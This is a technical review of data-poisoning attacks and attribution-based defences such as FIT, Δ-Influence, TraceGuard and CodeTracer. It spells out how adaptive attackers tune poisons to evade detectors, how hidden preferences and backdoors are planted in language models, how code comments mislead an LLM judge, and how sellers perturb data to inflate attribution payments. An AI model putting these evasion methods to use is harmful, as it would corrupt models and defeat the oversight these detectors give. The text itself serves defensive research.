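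A test input has a heavy upper tail if unusually many training examples have high anomaly scores for it. FIT measures this using the $\kappa$-th largest score, with $\kappa$ set to 10 in three of the four attacks Hammoudeh and Lowd studied and to 2 in the clean-label image attack. Suppose $\kappa=10$, and the training examples' scores for a photograph have a median of 0.02 and a spread of 0.05. If the tenth-highest score is 0.19, the tail measure is $(0.19-0.02)/0.05=3.4$, about what 25,000 normally distributed scores would give. If 40 poisons all score above 0.27, the measure exceeds 5, and the photograph moves up the list of suspected targets.

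The developer then runs the clean-up on the most suspicious input, typically one the model has misclassified. Each round removes every training example whose anomaly score exceeds a cut-off. In the image-poisoning experiments, the cut-off started at 3 and fell by 0.25 after each retraining.

Hammoudeh and Lowd judge both halves of the procedure by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). In a ranking of training examples, the precision at each poison is the share of examples up to and including it that are poisons. AUPRC is roughly the average of these precisions. If a dataset has three poisons and the ranking begins poison, poison, clean, poison, the precisions are 1, 1 and 0.75, which gives an AUPRC of 0.92. A random ranking has an AUPRC of about the poisons' share of the data, which is 0.015 for 150 poisons among 10,000 pictures. For a ranking of test inputs with only one target,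 AUPRC is one divided by the target's rank.

When attackers made no effort to hide, FIT identified the targets almost perfectly in both backdoor attacks and the text-poisoning attack. Its AUPRC was above 0.8 for the clean-label image attack.

### Choosing pictures that already score low

In some backdoor attacks the trigger is fixed, so the attacker can optimise only the choice of seed examples, the ordinary pictures that will carry the trigger. Hammoudeh and Lowd tested an attacker who chooses them to score low on GAS. The backdoor makes a classifier label automobiles as dogs when the picture has a small change to one pixel, a change to four pixels, or faint noise over the whole image.

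The attacker trains a surrogate of the defender's model with the same architecture, settings, clean data and random starting weights, though a real attacker would not know the starting weights. The attacker uses the surrogate to score 2,000 candidate pictures and poisons the 150 with the lowest scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd tried this with a surrogate trained on clean data and with one that already contained the backdoor. For comparison, they also tested TracInCP, the form of TracIn given in the first section and the basis of GAS.

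| How the attacker chose the pictures | AUPRC of GAS | AUPRC of TracInCP |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.997 | 0.613 |
| Lowest scores on a backdoored surrogate | 0.940 | 0.772 |
| Lowest scores on a clean surrogate | 0.925 | 0.356 |

At worst, GAS lost 7% of its AUPRC, falling to about 0.93. TracInCP, which does not normalise the gradients, lost 42% with the clean surrogate but improved with the backdoored one. An attacker who is unsure which method the defender uses could therefore make the poisons easier to find by choosing them to score low.

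The small loss for GAS makes sense because all 150 pictures still carry the same trigger, so its contribution to their gradients remains. But the test was fairly easy for the defender, since it used only the automobile-dog pair, on which GAS had been nearly perfect. When the same kinds of backdoor made the model classify airplanes as birds, GAS scored only 0.74 with the one-pixel trigger, even though the attacker had chosen the pictures at random. Hammoudeh and Lowd also report only how well they could detect the chosen pictures, not how often the backdoor still worked.

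The attacker also ranked the candidates one at a time, although poisons act as a group. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) describes a more capable way to choose poisons for language models. The attacker trains a surrogate to predict the effect of a whole set of examples from their content, then searches for the set with the strongest effect. An attacker could presumably extend the search to favour low attribution scores as well.

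### Adding the score to the attacker's objective

An attacker who can edit the poisons has more freedom. Hammoudeh and Lowd adapted the convex polytope attack, a clean-label image attack, partly because their method performed worst against it.

In the dog-and-fish attack from the first section, the doctored picture had almost the same features as the target. The convex polytope attack instead surrounds the target with several poisons whose weighted average matches it. If a linear final layer labels all the poisons "dog", it must also label their average, and therefore the target, "dog".

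To make the poisons score low as well, the attacker adds an estimate of their GAS scores to the quantity being minimised:

$$\min\ \ \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}\sum_{l=1}^{K}\cos\!\big(g_l^{(j)},\hat g^{(j)}\big)\;+\;\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{\big\lVert \phi_j(x_t)-\sum_{l} c_l^{(j)}\phi_j(x_l)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert \phi_j(x_t)\rVert^2}$$

There are $K$ poisons, $x_1$ to $x_K$, one target, $x_t$, and $m$ surrogate models. In surrogate $j$, $\phi_j(x)$ is a picture's features, $g_l^{(j)}$ is the gradient of poison $l$, and $\hat g^{(j)}$ is the gradient of the target. The weights $c_l^{(j)}$ are non-negative and add up to 1. The first term adds up the cosines on which GAS is based, and the second measures how far the weighted average of the poisons is from the target. The attacker sets $\lambda$ to balance hiding against succeeding. A limit on the change to each pixel keeps the pictures looking natural.

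A small example shows why the two aims can be compatible. Suppose the target has features (1, 0) and the attacker uses two poisons at (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose average is the target. In the final layer of a two-class logistic model, each gradient is a multiple of the features, so each poison has a cosine of 0.71 with the target. If the attacker moves the poisons out to (1, 2) and (1, −2), the average stays the same but each cosine falls to 0.45. The attacker has less freedom in a real network, because the pixel limit restricts how far the features can move and GAS also uses gradients from earlier layers. *SAGE* (2026), which proposes a detector that compares new examples with verified poisons, warns that an attacker could similarly make the poisons more varied and accept that each will be less effective, but it leaves testing this to future work.

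The attacker can't compute the true GAS scores in advance, because they depend on the whole training run, which depends on the poisons. Hammoudeh and Lowd's attacker therefore trains one surrogate model on the clean data, starting from the same pre-trained weights as the defender, and estimates the scores from copies of it saved during that run. The estimate involves dividing by the gradients' lengths, which links every weight to every other and increased the memory needed at least twelvefold. Hammoudeh and Lowd's graphics cards had 11.5 GB of memory, so they had to cut the number of poisons from 50 to 40 and use only four saved copies.

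The attack succeeded 64.3% of the time with $\lambda=0$, when the attacker makes no effort to hide. The success rate fell to 63.1% at $\lambda=0.01$, 50.0% at 0.02 and 4.8% at 0.1. Hammoudeh and Lowd chose 0.01 for their main test because it was the largest value that did not significantly weaken the attack.

| True class and attacker's label | Poison AUPRC without hiding | Poison AUPRC with hiding | Target AUPRC without hiding | Target AUPRC with hiding | Attack success with hiding | Poisons removed with hiding |
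|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, labelled dog | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 76.2% | 36.0% |
| Dog, labelled bird | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 57.1% | 21.6% |
| Frog, labelled deer | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 38.1% | 17.5% |
| Deer, labelled frog | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 81.0% | 85.0% |
| Average | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 63.1% | 40.0% |

The attack success column gives the rate before the clean-up, and the last two columns are for removal with GAS. On average, the AUPRC fell by 7% for finding poisons and by 9% for finding the target. The clean-up removed only 0.05% of the clean data, about a dozen of 25,000 pictures.

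### How far the results support the defence

Hammoudeh and Lowd conclude that their method still identifies the poisons and the target and then stops the attack. The evidence reasonably supports the claim about identification for the attack they tested. The claim that the method stops the attack needs more caution because, as with the ordinary attacks, the stopping rule guarantees a success rate of zero after the clean-up. Any ranking of the training data, even a random one, would eventually achieve this.

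The clean-up also leaves many poisons in place. In the frog-to-deer case, it removed about 7 of the 40, which was enough because the attack was already weak, succeeding 38.1% of the time. In the deer-to-frog case, where the attack succeeded most often, the developer had to remove 34 of the 40. The stopping rule checks only the model just trained, but training involves chance, so a target that is safe after one retraining might flip again after another.

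These clean-ups also started with the correct target. A developer using FIT has to find the target first, so the fall in target AUPRC from 0.86 to 0.78 may matter more in practice than the fall for poisons. Hammoudeh and Lowd convert this into a change in the target's average rank from 1.16 to 1.28, but they calculate those ranks by dividing one by the average AUPRC, which understates the ordinary average when ranks vary. For example, a target that ranks first in seven of ten trials and fourth in the other three has an average AUPRC of 0.775 and an average rank of 1.9. In that example, a developer who investigated only the top suspect would miss the target in three of the ten trials.

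Hiding also reduces attack success less than the headline comparison suggests. Hammoudeh and Lowd compare the 7% fall in detection with a 19% fall in attack success, from 77.9% in the original attack to 63.1%. But success had already dropped to 64.3% before the attacker tried to hide the poisons. They checked separately that using 40 poisons instead of 50 made no meaningful difference, so the likely cause of that earlier drop is the smaller number of surrogate copies, which was limited by memory. The memory limit therefore accounts for 13.6 of the 14.8 percentage points lost, and hiding for only 1.2. An attacker with more memory could use more copies, which would probably restore much of the lost success and also give a better estimate of the scores to minimise. Current graphics cards have several times as much memory as the ones in this experiment.

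The results are also noisy. With ten trials per pair, and assuming independent runs, the standard error is about 0.04 for the change in poison AUPRC and 0.06 for the change in target AUPRC. The measured changes, 0.05 and 0.08, are only slightly larger, so the true effect of hiding could be close to zero or more than twice what the experiment found. There are also no detection results for $\lambda=0.02$, where half the attacks still succeeded. Some attackers would accept that success rate if it made their poisons much harder to find.

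Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried a version of GAS that uses only the model's starting weights. Its average AUPRC rose from 0.65 to 0.73 when the attacker tried to hide the poisons, and it found them slightly better than full GAS did. Results varied widely between trials, so the improvement may be due to chance. If it is real, a defender could benefit from computing scores in a way the attacker did not anticipate.

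Even a precise AUPRC would be an imperfect guide to safety. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied a backdoor that an attacker plants by changing 3% of the training labels without altering any images. They compared several ways of finding the changed labels, none based on attribution, and retrained the model after each clean-up. On one pair of classes, the method that ranked the changed labels better left attack success 2.6 times as high as a competing method did. The kind of detector that did best against the ordinary attack was the first to fail against an attacker who had the defender's scoring code.

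### Where detection may fail

Hammoudeh and Lowd list three situations in which FIT may miss an attack:

- There are too few poisons compared with $\kappa$.
- The poisons make up a large share of the training data, such as 10%.
- The poisons appear no more influential on the target than clean examples do.

FIT can miss a target when an attack uses very few poisons. In the dog-and-fish classifier, one doctored picture was enough for the attack to work. A single poison raises only the target's highest anomaly score, and FIT with $\kappa=2$ ranks test inputs by their second highest. The developer could set $\kappa=1$, but then an ordinary photograph with one near-duplicate in the training set might also look like a target.

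Hammoudeh and Lowd regard this as a risk only when the target is easy to influence. They chose their image targets at random, but a real attacker may be able to choose an easy one. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, argue that average success over random targets hides large differences between them. They use only information from a clean model to predict which targets are easiest and hardest to poison. They aim to help defenders protect the most vulnerable inputs, but an attacker with access to a similar model could use the same predictions to find a target that needs few poisons.

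Hammoudeh and Lowd say that poisoning a large share of the data requires a very powerful attacker, who would be hard to stop in any case. That is less reassuring when a developer buys or downloads a whole fine-tuning dataset. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write short answers to ordinary instructions while secretly favouring something, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism. They removed every answer in which they could detect the preference, then trained other models on the rest. Those models usually picked up the preference anyway, and the attack survived eleven defences, including one that paraphrased every answer.

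In most of these datasets, every example was a poison. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean data, success depended on the proportion of poisons, not their number. For example, 2,000 poisons among 5,000 examples worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. None of the eleven defences used attribution, so the experiments do not test FIT directly. But FIT works by finding a few strong influences against a background of weak ones, and a dataset made entirely of poisons has no such background.

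In the two adaptive attacks above, the attacker tried to make poisons seem no more influential than clean data, but neither attack came close. A newer test, in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), had somewhat more success against a different filter. It used models that summarise text, with poisons making up 10% of the training data. When the poisons were spread evenly across the range of influence scores, the share that an influence-based filter caught fell from 90.4% to 73.8%, averaged over nine models and six datasets. A separate test of the finished models still flagged all the poisoned ones, though the average result was 8.1 against a threshold of 7.5.

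The poisons cannot have been evenly spread across the scores the filter used, or it would have caught the same share of poisons as of clean data. Either training on the poisons pushed their scores back up, or the filter used something besides influence.

In language models, poisoned examples may score low even when the attacker makes no attempt to lower their scores. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) tested attribution methods on 5,000 instruction examples, 5% of which carried a backdoor. Gradient-based methods consistently did badly at finding the backdoored examples, which the paper puts down to their close similarity to the clean ones. Its own method, which uses the model's internal representations, reached an AUPRC of nearly 1 on the same data, so the poisons had left a clear trace that the gradient-based scores missed. An attacker who knew about this method would try to hide that trace,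 just as Hammoudeh and Lowd's attacker targeted GAS.

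## How far a working poison can hide from a detector

None of the attackers in the previous section could make their poisons look ordinary to Hammoudeh and Lowd's detector. Perhaps those attacks were too weak, but there may also be a more general limit. An attack works only if the poisons together change a prediction, and attribution scores estimate how much each example contributes to that change.

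### A budget for the attacker

If attribution scores are accurate and additive, a group's effect on the target equals the sum of its members' scores. If changing the prediction takes a total effect of $T$, an attacker's $K$ poisons must then have an average score of $T/K$, so the attacker can lower one poison's score only by raising another's.

As an invented example, suppose the attack needs a push of 10 units and the scores of 50,000 clean examples are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05.

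| Poisons | Average score | Standard deviations above the clean mean | Clean examples that score higher | Sum of scores, in standard deviations for a random clean group of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.2 | 4 | about 2 | 28 |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.4 | about 17,000 | 8.9 |
| 5,000 | 0.002 | 0.04 | about 24,000 | 2.8 |

Fifty poisons would be easy to find, but 500 could all have scores near the middle of the clean data's scores. The budget argument therefore shows that a small number of poisons cannot all score low, but it is much weaker when there are many.

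The last column shows that the poisons stand out as a group for longer than they do individually, because the sum of $K$ independent clean scores has a standard deviation of only $0.05\sqrt K$. But the developer doesn't know which examples are in the group, and can't find them by picking the highest scores, because the scores of the 500 highest-scoring clean examples would add up to about 67 units, far more than the poisons' 10. The developer needs some other reason to group examples together, such as a phrase they share.

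### What it costs to get round the budget

The simplest way around this is to use more poisons, but the attacker then has to control more of the data. In the illustration, going from 50 poisons to 500 means supplying about 1% of the training set instead of 0.1%. That is easy for someone who sells the whole dataset but hard for someone who posts pictures and hopes a scraper collects them.

The defence in *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* assumes that effective poisons must have disproportionately high influence. This assumption is weakest when poisons make up a large share of the data, as in some of the paper's tests, where up to half of the examples are poisons. The defence also needs a reference set of clean documents to calculate influence scores. If the developer has none, the paper suggests using the training examples with the lowest influence. An attacker who had spread the effect over many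 weak poisons might then get some of them into the reference set.

A second way to evade the detector is to exploit estimation error, so that a poison scores less than its true effect. At a leverage of 0.9, the ordinary influence function estimates only about a tenth of a poison's true effect, so fifty poisons with effects of 0.2 could each score about 0.02. However, leverage that high requires each poison to have features that almost no other example shares, which makes it unusual enough for an anomaly filter to flag. The developer can also correct the error by using the rescaled influence function.

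The attacker also has to guess which score the developer will use. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* compared rankings on a classifier of clothing pictures simple enough that exact effects can be computed. The ranking by influence function had almost no correlation with the ranking by the exact effect of one extra training step on each example, which is the quantity that a gradient dot product approximates. Both rankings are valid, but they measure different effects, so a poison that scores low on one may score high on the other.

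A third way to hide poisons is to use ones that interact, because a group can have a larger effect than the sum of its members' scores. In the earlier example of ten identical copies, the scores summed to 10, but removing all ten changed the prediction by 100. However, these poisons resemble each other, so a developer can look for them by searching for near-copies, without computing any attribution scores.

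*Through the Stealth Lens* (2025) makes a parallel argument about language models that answer questions from retrieved documents, some of which an attacker has planted. If the attack succeeds with only a small fraction of the documents, those documents must have an unusually large influence on the answer. The paper calls this trade-off fundamental but warns that finding the evidence could take an infeasible amount of computation. Checking every possible group of 500 training examples, for instance, would be infeasible.

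### Changing the test input

Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Δ-Influence*, tried to reduce estimation error while still relying on influence functions. They poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and gave the defender one misclassified test image to start from. They first tested two modern approximations of the influence function, EK-FAC and TRAK, and found them inadequate for deep networks. In one of the attacks, a clean-label attack called Witches' Brew that adds imperceptible patterns to images, only 0.8% of the images EK-FAC flagged and 1.0% of those TRAK flagged were poisons, compared with the 1% expected from random selection.

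Li, Li and colleagues cite earlier studies that reached the same conclusion, but they do not isolate the cause. The low-loss penalty and redundancy could both contribute. More recently, *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) placed a small black-and-white grid on 1% of CIFAR-10 images, creating a backdoor that worked almost every time. Influence-based methods also did poorly at finding those images.

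Δ-Influence looks at how each training example's score changes when the defender alters the test input. The defender gives the misclassified image $x'$ a random label in place of the predicted one and applies an ordinary alteration, such as blurring, rotation or a colour change. For training example $z$ and alteration $g_j$, the change is

$$\Delta_j(z)=\text{score}(z,g_j(z'))-\text{score}(z,z'),$$

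where $z'$ is the test image with its predicted label. A poison's score should drop every time, because the poison taught the model to connect this input with this label. A clean example's score may go up or down. The defender repeats the test with several alterations and flags the examples whose scores drop by more than a set threshold in nearly all of them.

A short calculation suggests why changing the label helps. Let $f_c(x')$ be the network's raw output for class $c$, before it converts the outputs into probabilities. The usual classification loss for label $c$ is a term that is the same for every label, minus $f_c(x')$. If the defender changes only the label, from the prediction $\hat y$ to a random label $r$, the shared term cancels:

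$$\nabla\ell(x',r)-\nabla\ell(x',\hat y)=\nabla f_{\hat y}(x')-\nabla f_r(x').$$

The change in score is therefore the training example's influence on the gap between two outputs. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* similarly switched from a loss to a margin, which helped it find planted examples in a language model. The switch would not change the ranking if there were only two classes.

The table gives the share of poisons found on CIFAR-10, followed by the share of flagged images that were poisons.

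| Attack | EK-FAC | Changing only the label | Changing label and image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 100%, 2.9% | 100%, 6.3% | 100%, 13.3% |
| Witches' Brew | 17.4%, 0.8% | 24.2%, 1.2% | 19.4%, 3.3% |
| Small patch in the corner | 67.1%, 2.8% | 97.5%, 4.0% | 99.1%, 17.6% |

Changing the label finds more poisons than altering the image, but it also flags more clean data. Most flagged images are clean. For the corner patch, the defender would discard about 2,300 clean images to remove 496 poisons. Removing the flagged images and retraining still reduced the success rate of all three attacks to below 5% on both CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. Plain EK-FAC achieved this in three of the six cases.

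The method found fewer than a fifth of the Witches' Brew poisons, yet removing those 97 or so, along with roughly 2,800 clean images it also flagged, stopped the attack completely. Removing the other 403 poisons instead left the attack working every time. A few poisons seem to account for nearly all of the attack's effect, and they are the ones the method finds. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the second removal took out no clean images, and some of those taken out in the first may have mattered to the attack as well.

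Li, Li and colleagues do not report a test against an attacker who knows the method. Such an attacker could probably still exploit the low-loss penalty, which would shrink a poison's scores before and after the alteration, and so shrink the difference between them.

### Looking for patterns that poisons share

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the other approach suggested by the budget argument, which is to look for groups. It filters collections of images with captions or other text before anyone trains a model on them.

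They start from what a successful attack has to achieve. Let $\Delta J$ be the amount by which the poisons strengthen the attacker's chosen behaviour, and suppose that the attack needs at least $\kappa$. Let $\epsilon$ be the poisons' share of the data, and $\mathcal Z$ the set of patterns that poisons share, such as a trigger phrase or a habit of pairing one concept with another. Each pattern $z$ makes a contribution $I(z)$, and $R$ covers interactions and approximation error:

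$$\Delta J=R+\epsilon\sum_{z\in\mathcal Z}I(z)\ge\kappa,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \max_{z}I(z)\ge\frac{\kappa-|R|}{\epsilon\,|\mathcal Z|}.$$

This applies the budget argument to patterns instead of individual poisons. At least one pattern must contribute at least the average amount. The attacker can lower that average by adding poisons, which raises $\epsilon$, or by using more patterns. The derivation assumes $|R|$ is smaller than $\kappa$, which excludes attacks that work through interactions alone.

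A pattern's contribution depends on how many poisons carry it and on whether their gradients point the same way. The average of a hundred gradients of length 1 has length 1 if they all point the same way, but only about 0.1 if their directions are unrelated. Li, Xiao and colleagues reason that poisons with a common purpose must resemble one another in some respect, or their effects would cancel.

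The defender can't observe these gradients before training, so TraceGuard uses six features that it computes with CLIP, a public model that represents images and text in a common form. Suppose an attacker has added the phrase "ripe banana" to the captions of unrelated photographs. TraceGuard checks:

- whether similar pictures have similar captions, and whether similar captions go with similar pictures (two features)
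- whether moving from an example to similar pictures and then to similar captions leads to the same places as moving in the opposite order
- how much similarity is lost between an example's neighbours in one medium and the same neighbours in the other
- how common the caption's most frequent phrase is in the whole collection
- whether deleting a phrase makes the caption fit better with those of similar pictures

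No single feature exposes every attack, and an unusual but benign example can have an extreme value on any feature. TraceGuard therefore combines the features into five rankings and counts how many of them place each example in the top 10%. It uses the ranking whose top examples also rank highly in the others. To choose how far down that ranking to cut, it calculates $c$, the average count inside the cut minus the average count outside, for each candidate fraction $p$ of the data, and takes the fraction that maximises $p(c-2)$.

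Suppose the top 5% of examples appear in 3.5 of the five top tenths on average, and the rest in 0.34. Then $c$ is 3.16 and the result is 0.058. If the top 10% appear in 2.6 on average and the rest in 0.27, the result is only 0.033, so TraceGuard would select the top 5%. It then tries to improve the selection by searching for other examples that contain the same uncommon phrases, or by cutting where a feature's values drop sharply.

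Across 19 attacks, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisons and 5.4% of the clean data. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poisons and 23.0% of the clean data. In 13 of the 19 cases, the attack measure was at most 1% after training on the filtered data. In one of the other six, TraceGuard caught 91% of the poisons, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. When Li, Xiao and colleagues trained another model without any of that attack's poisons, the success rate fell to 1.6%, so the poisons TraceGuard missed were enough for the attack to work.

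TraceGuard's detection step uses no attribution scores. Influence is used only to justify the choice of features, and the features can correlate poorly with it. Li, Xiao and colleagues compared the features with gradient-based estimates of influence for three attacks. The best correlation for one attack was 0.76. For another, Text-Guided Backdoor, the correlations ranged from −0.05 to 0.26, although the filter had removed all of that attack's poisons.

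### An attacker who knows the filter

Li, Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker with complete knowledge of TraceGuard. This attacker could vary the wording of the target text and use the same CLIP model to make small pixel changes so that the poisons' image and text neighbours agreed better. The table shows averages over three training runs.

| Attack | Attacker's changes | Success without the filter | Poisons removed | Success after filtering |
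|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | None | 87.4% | 100% | 4.2% |
| BadCLIP++ | Four wordings | 87.3% | 100% | 9.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | Images | 8.8% | 99.7% | 9.4% |
| BadCLIP++ | Images and four wordings | 8.1% | 1.0% | 10.2% |
| MP-Nav | None | 94.3% | 100% | 0.7% |
| MP-Nav | Images and four wordings | 2.6% | 80.0% | 1.0% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | None | 26.5% | 100% | 1.6% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | Two wordings | 33.9% | 12.7% | 16.5% |

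Poisons for BadCLIP++, an attack on models that match images with captions, could evade the TraceGuard filter almost completely, but only when the attack had nearly stopped working. This may not reflect the trade-off the budget argument predicts, because changing only the images ruined the attack just as thoroughly while TraceGuard still caught 99.7% of the poisons. The loss of success therefore came mainly from altering the pixels, which may have damaged the trigger. An attacker who optimised for evasion and success together might do better. Li, Xiao and colleagues accept that their results do not prove that every evasion must weaken the attack.

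Text-Guided Backdoor is a counterexample within the same experiment. Its attacker needed only two alternative wordings to get most of the poisons past the filter, with no sign of a large drop in success. The measured success rate rose from 26.5% to 33.9%, but this increase means little because results varied by about 19 percentage points between training runs.

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) offers better evidence that hiding a poison can weaken the attack. Its detector searches a fine-tuned language model's responses for recurring strings absent from the original model's responses. The attacker knows this and removes recurring strings from the poisons. The attack was weaker in all twelve models trained on the altered poisons, and its success rate fell by a median of 56 percentage points. Only two attacks still counted as successful, and the detector caught both, one of them narrowly. It missed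 five models, but the attacks in those models no longer worked. Two of the six original poisoning set-ups had failed before the attacker tried to hide them, so the test covers only four attacks that worked to begin with.

TraceGuard also has trouble detecting small attacks. Li, Xiao and colleagues varied the amount of BadCLIP++ poison in the data, and at each of the four rates they tested below 5%, the filter discarded 10% of the data but found none of the poisons. An accurate attribution score should become more useful as the number of poisons falls, because each one needs a larger effect for the attack to work. TraceGuard instead measures relationships between examples, which can be harder to detect when there are fewer poisons. These relationships also occur in clean data, where the filter removed between 5% and 10% of three collections and 20% of a mixture.

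### Tracing insecure code

Some behaviours limit what a poison can look like. If an attacker wants a code-completion model to write a particular kind of insecure code, the training data will usually contain code of that kind. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) uses this to trace bad completions to their sources. Its system, CodeTracer, needs only a user's report of an insecure completion and the fine-tuning data.

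One test case involves jinja2, a Python library that builds web pages from templates. If misused, it can run code supplied by a visitor to the site. CodeTracer first uses a language model to describe the flaw in the reported completion, list ways it might be disguised, and extract the insecure snippet. This description is the completion's fingerprint.

Next, CodeTracer splits every training file $d$ into its functions, $d_1$ to $d_n$. A pre-trained code model converts each function and the snippet $\hat c$ into vectors, written $e(\cdot)$, and the file's relevance is that of its closest function:

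$$\mathcal H(\hat c,d)=\max_{1\le i\le n}\cos\!\big(e(\hat c),e(d_i)\big).$$

Taking the maximum prevents an attacker from hiding one bad function in a long, harmless file, where the other code would dilute the function's effect on a vector for the whole file. CodeTracer keeps the 500 most relevant files and asks the language model whether each one contains the unsafe behaviour described in the fingerprint.

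In most tests, the training set held 80,000 clean files and 20 poisons. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisons across eight attacks and three kinds of flaw, and after the detected poisons were removed, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time. Gao, Quan and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.00, which is correct to two decimal places. But in the tests with 20 poisons, CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files, so most of the files it flagged were clean.

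The adaptive attacker knows how CodeTracer works and tries two ways to evade it. Embedding perturbation pads the malicious function with irrelevant code so that its vector moves away from the snippet's. Adversarial prompting adds comments telling the language model that the nearby code is only a test and that it should not analyse it. The table shows the share of poisons each detection method missed in the jinja2 case.

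| Method | Embedding perturbation | Adversarial prompting |
|---|---|---|
| CodeTracer | 5% | 2% |
| RAGForensics, which retrieves likely sources and has a language model judge them | 51% | 47% |
| Context-Cite, which estimates how each file affects the output | 82% | 78% |
| Step-by-Step, which asks a language model about one file at a time | 83% | 67% |

These rival methods were already performing poorly before the adaptive attacks. Context-Cite, for example, had missed at least 76% of the poisons in every ordinary jinja2 attack. Its designers built it to trace answers to documents in a model's prompt, not to detect poisoned data.

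Gao, Quan and colleagues did not compare CodeTracer with gradient-based attribution because, they said, companies do not store gradients during fine-tuning. A company that still has the model could compute them afterwards, although this would take a lot of computation for millions of files. The results therefore do not show whether attribution would have found the same poisons. CodeTracer finds files that contain the same flaw, but does not estimate whether training on those files taught the model that flaw.

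The two adaptive attacks were also fairly mild, because the attacker did not optimise the added padding and comments against the code model or the language model. Gao, Quan and colleagues credit CodeTracer's resistance to padding partly to the division into functions. That explains why padding elsewhere in the file fails, but their attacker put the padding inside the malicious function, where it affects the vector. An attacker who searched for the padding that moves the vector furthest might push more poisons out of the top 500. The results also give only the share of poisons missed, so they do not show whether the padded backdoors still worked.

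CodeTracer relies on a visible resemblance between the training data and the bad behaviour. It missed only 2% of the poisons when an attacker split the insecure code across several functions that were each harmless alone. But when Draganov and colleagues removed every answer in which they could detect a preference, the remaining poisons still passed it on. A system that searches for training examples resembling the behaviour would have little to find in them.

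## Perturbing ordinary data so that it scores high

Unlike a saboteur, a seller whose pay depends on attribution scores wants them to be high. The seller could mislabel some images, since mislabelled examples often have high self-influence, but a buyer can check labels. The three attacks in this section keep every label correct and change only the input. The Shadow Attack and the Outlier Attack, both from Wang and colleagues, make small changes. The third attack, from Do and colleagues, replaces each image with a kind of mathematical inverse that is unrecognizable.

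### The seller's share

Markets of this kind are starting to appear. *Computational Copyright* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposes that companies selling AI-generated music pay royalties to the musicians whose recordings influenced each track. STIM, a Swedish society that collects royalties for songwriters, has an AI licence that ties payment for generated music to attribution. STIM calls attribution a "relatively new and untested method" and plans to use a different rule wherever the scores prove unreliable. It divides the separate payment for training equally among the licensed works, so false scores would not affect that payment.

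Wang and colleagues measure an attack by the seller's compensation share. Under their rule of paying for the top $k$ training examples for each validation example, a seller who supplied the examples $S$ receives

$$c(S)=\frac{1}{k|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\big|\text{Top}_k(v)\cap S\big|,$$

where $V$ is the validation set. This is the fraction of all paid places that the seller's examples occupy. The total is fixed, so whatever one seller gains, the others lose.

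The developer trains a model, pays for the data, then collects more from the same sellers and trains again, so a seller can use the first round to prepare for the second. But the seller must deliver the new data before the second model exists, so both attacks depend on a guess about how that model will treat the altered examples.

### The Shadow Attack

In the Shadow Attack, the seller trains several "shadow models" on data similar to the developer's and holds out some of that data to stand in for the validation set. Shadow models come from membership inference, where an attacker tries to determine whether a particular example was in a model's training set.

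The seller then looks for a small change to each picture that raises its gradient dot product with the stand-in validation examples. In outline, for a picture $x$ with label $y$, the seller solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \frac{1}{M|V'|}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{v\in V'}\nabla\ell\big(w_m,(x',y)\big)\cdot\nabla\ell(w_m,v)\qquad\text{with}\quad\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r.$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_M$ are the weights of the $M$ shadow models, $V'$ is the stand-in validation set, and $r$ limits how far the picture may change. The seller solves this by gradient ascent, repeatedly changing the pixels by a small step in the direction that raises the sum fastest. Averaging over several models favours changes that don't depend on the peculiarities of any one model. The developer may use another attribution method, but many methods build on this dot product, so raising it will probably raise the score under that method too.

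Logistic regression shows what the search does to a picture. The picture's gradient is again $(\hat y-y)x$. If $g$ is the gradient of a validation example, the dot product is $(\hat y-y)\,x\cdot g$, and its derivative with respect to the picture's features is

$$(\hat y-y)\,g\;+\;\hat y(1-\hat y)\,(x\cdot g)\,w.$$

The first term aligns the picture's gradient more closely with the validation example's. When the score is already positive, the second term enlarges the picture's gradient by changing the picture so that the model is less sure of the correct label, which raises the loss. The seller needs both terms because a picture that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence has a small gradient, however well aligned it is.

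Suppose a model has weights (1, 0.5) and the validation set contains a dog picture with features (1, 2). The seller has another dog picture with features (2, 0) and can change each feature by up to 0.5.

| Change to the seller's picture | New features | Probability of "dog" | Feature dot product with the validation dog | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 0.88 | 2 | 0.028 |
| Raise both features | (2.5, 0.5) | 0.94 | 3.5 | 0.025 |
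| Lower the first, raise the second | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.85 | 2.5 | 0.044 |
| Lower both features | (1.5, −0.5) | 0.78 | 0.5 | 0.013 |

Raising both features gives the largest overlap with the validation dog, but the score falls because the model becomes more confident about the picture, which shrinks the picture's gradient. Lowering both makes the picture harder to classify, but its gradient points in a less useful direction. The score rises most in the third row, by 55%. Gradient ascent would find this change because the derivative above is negative for the first feature and positive for the second.

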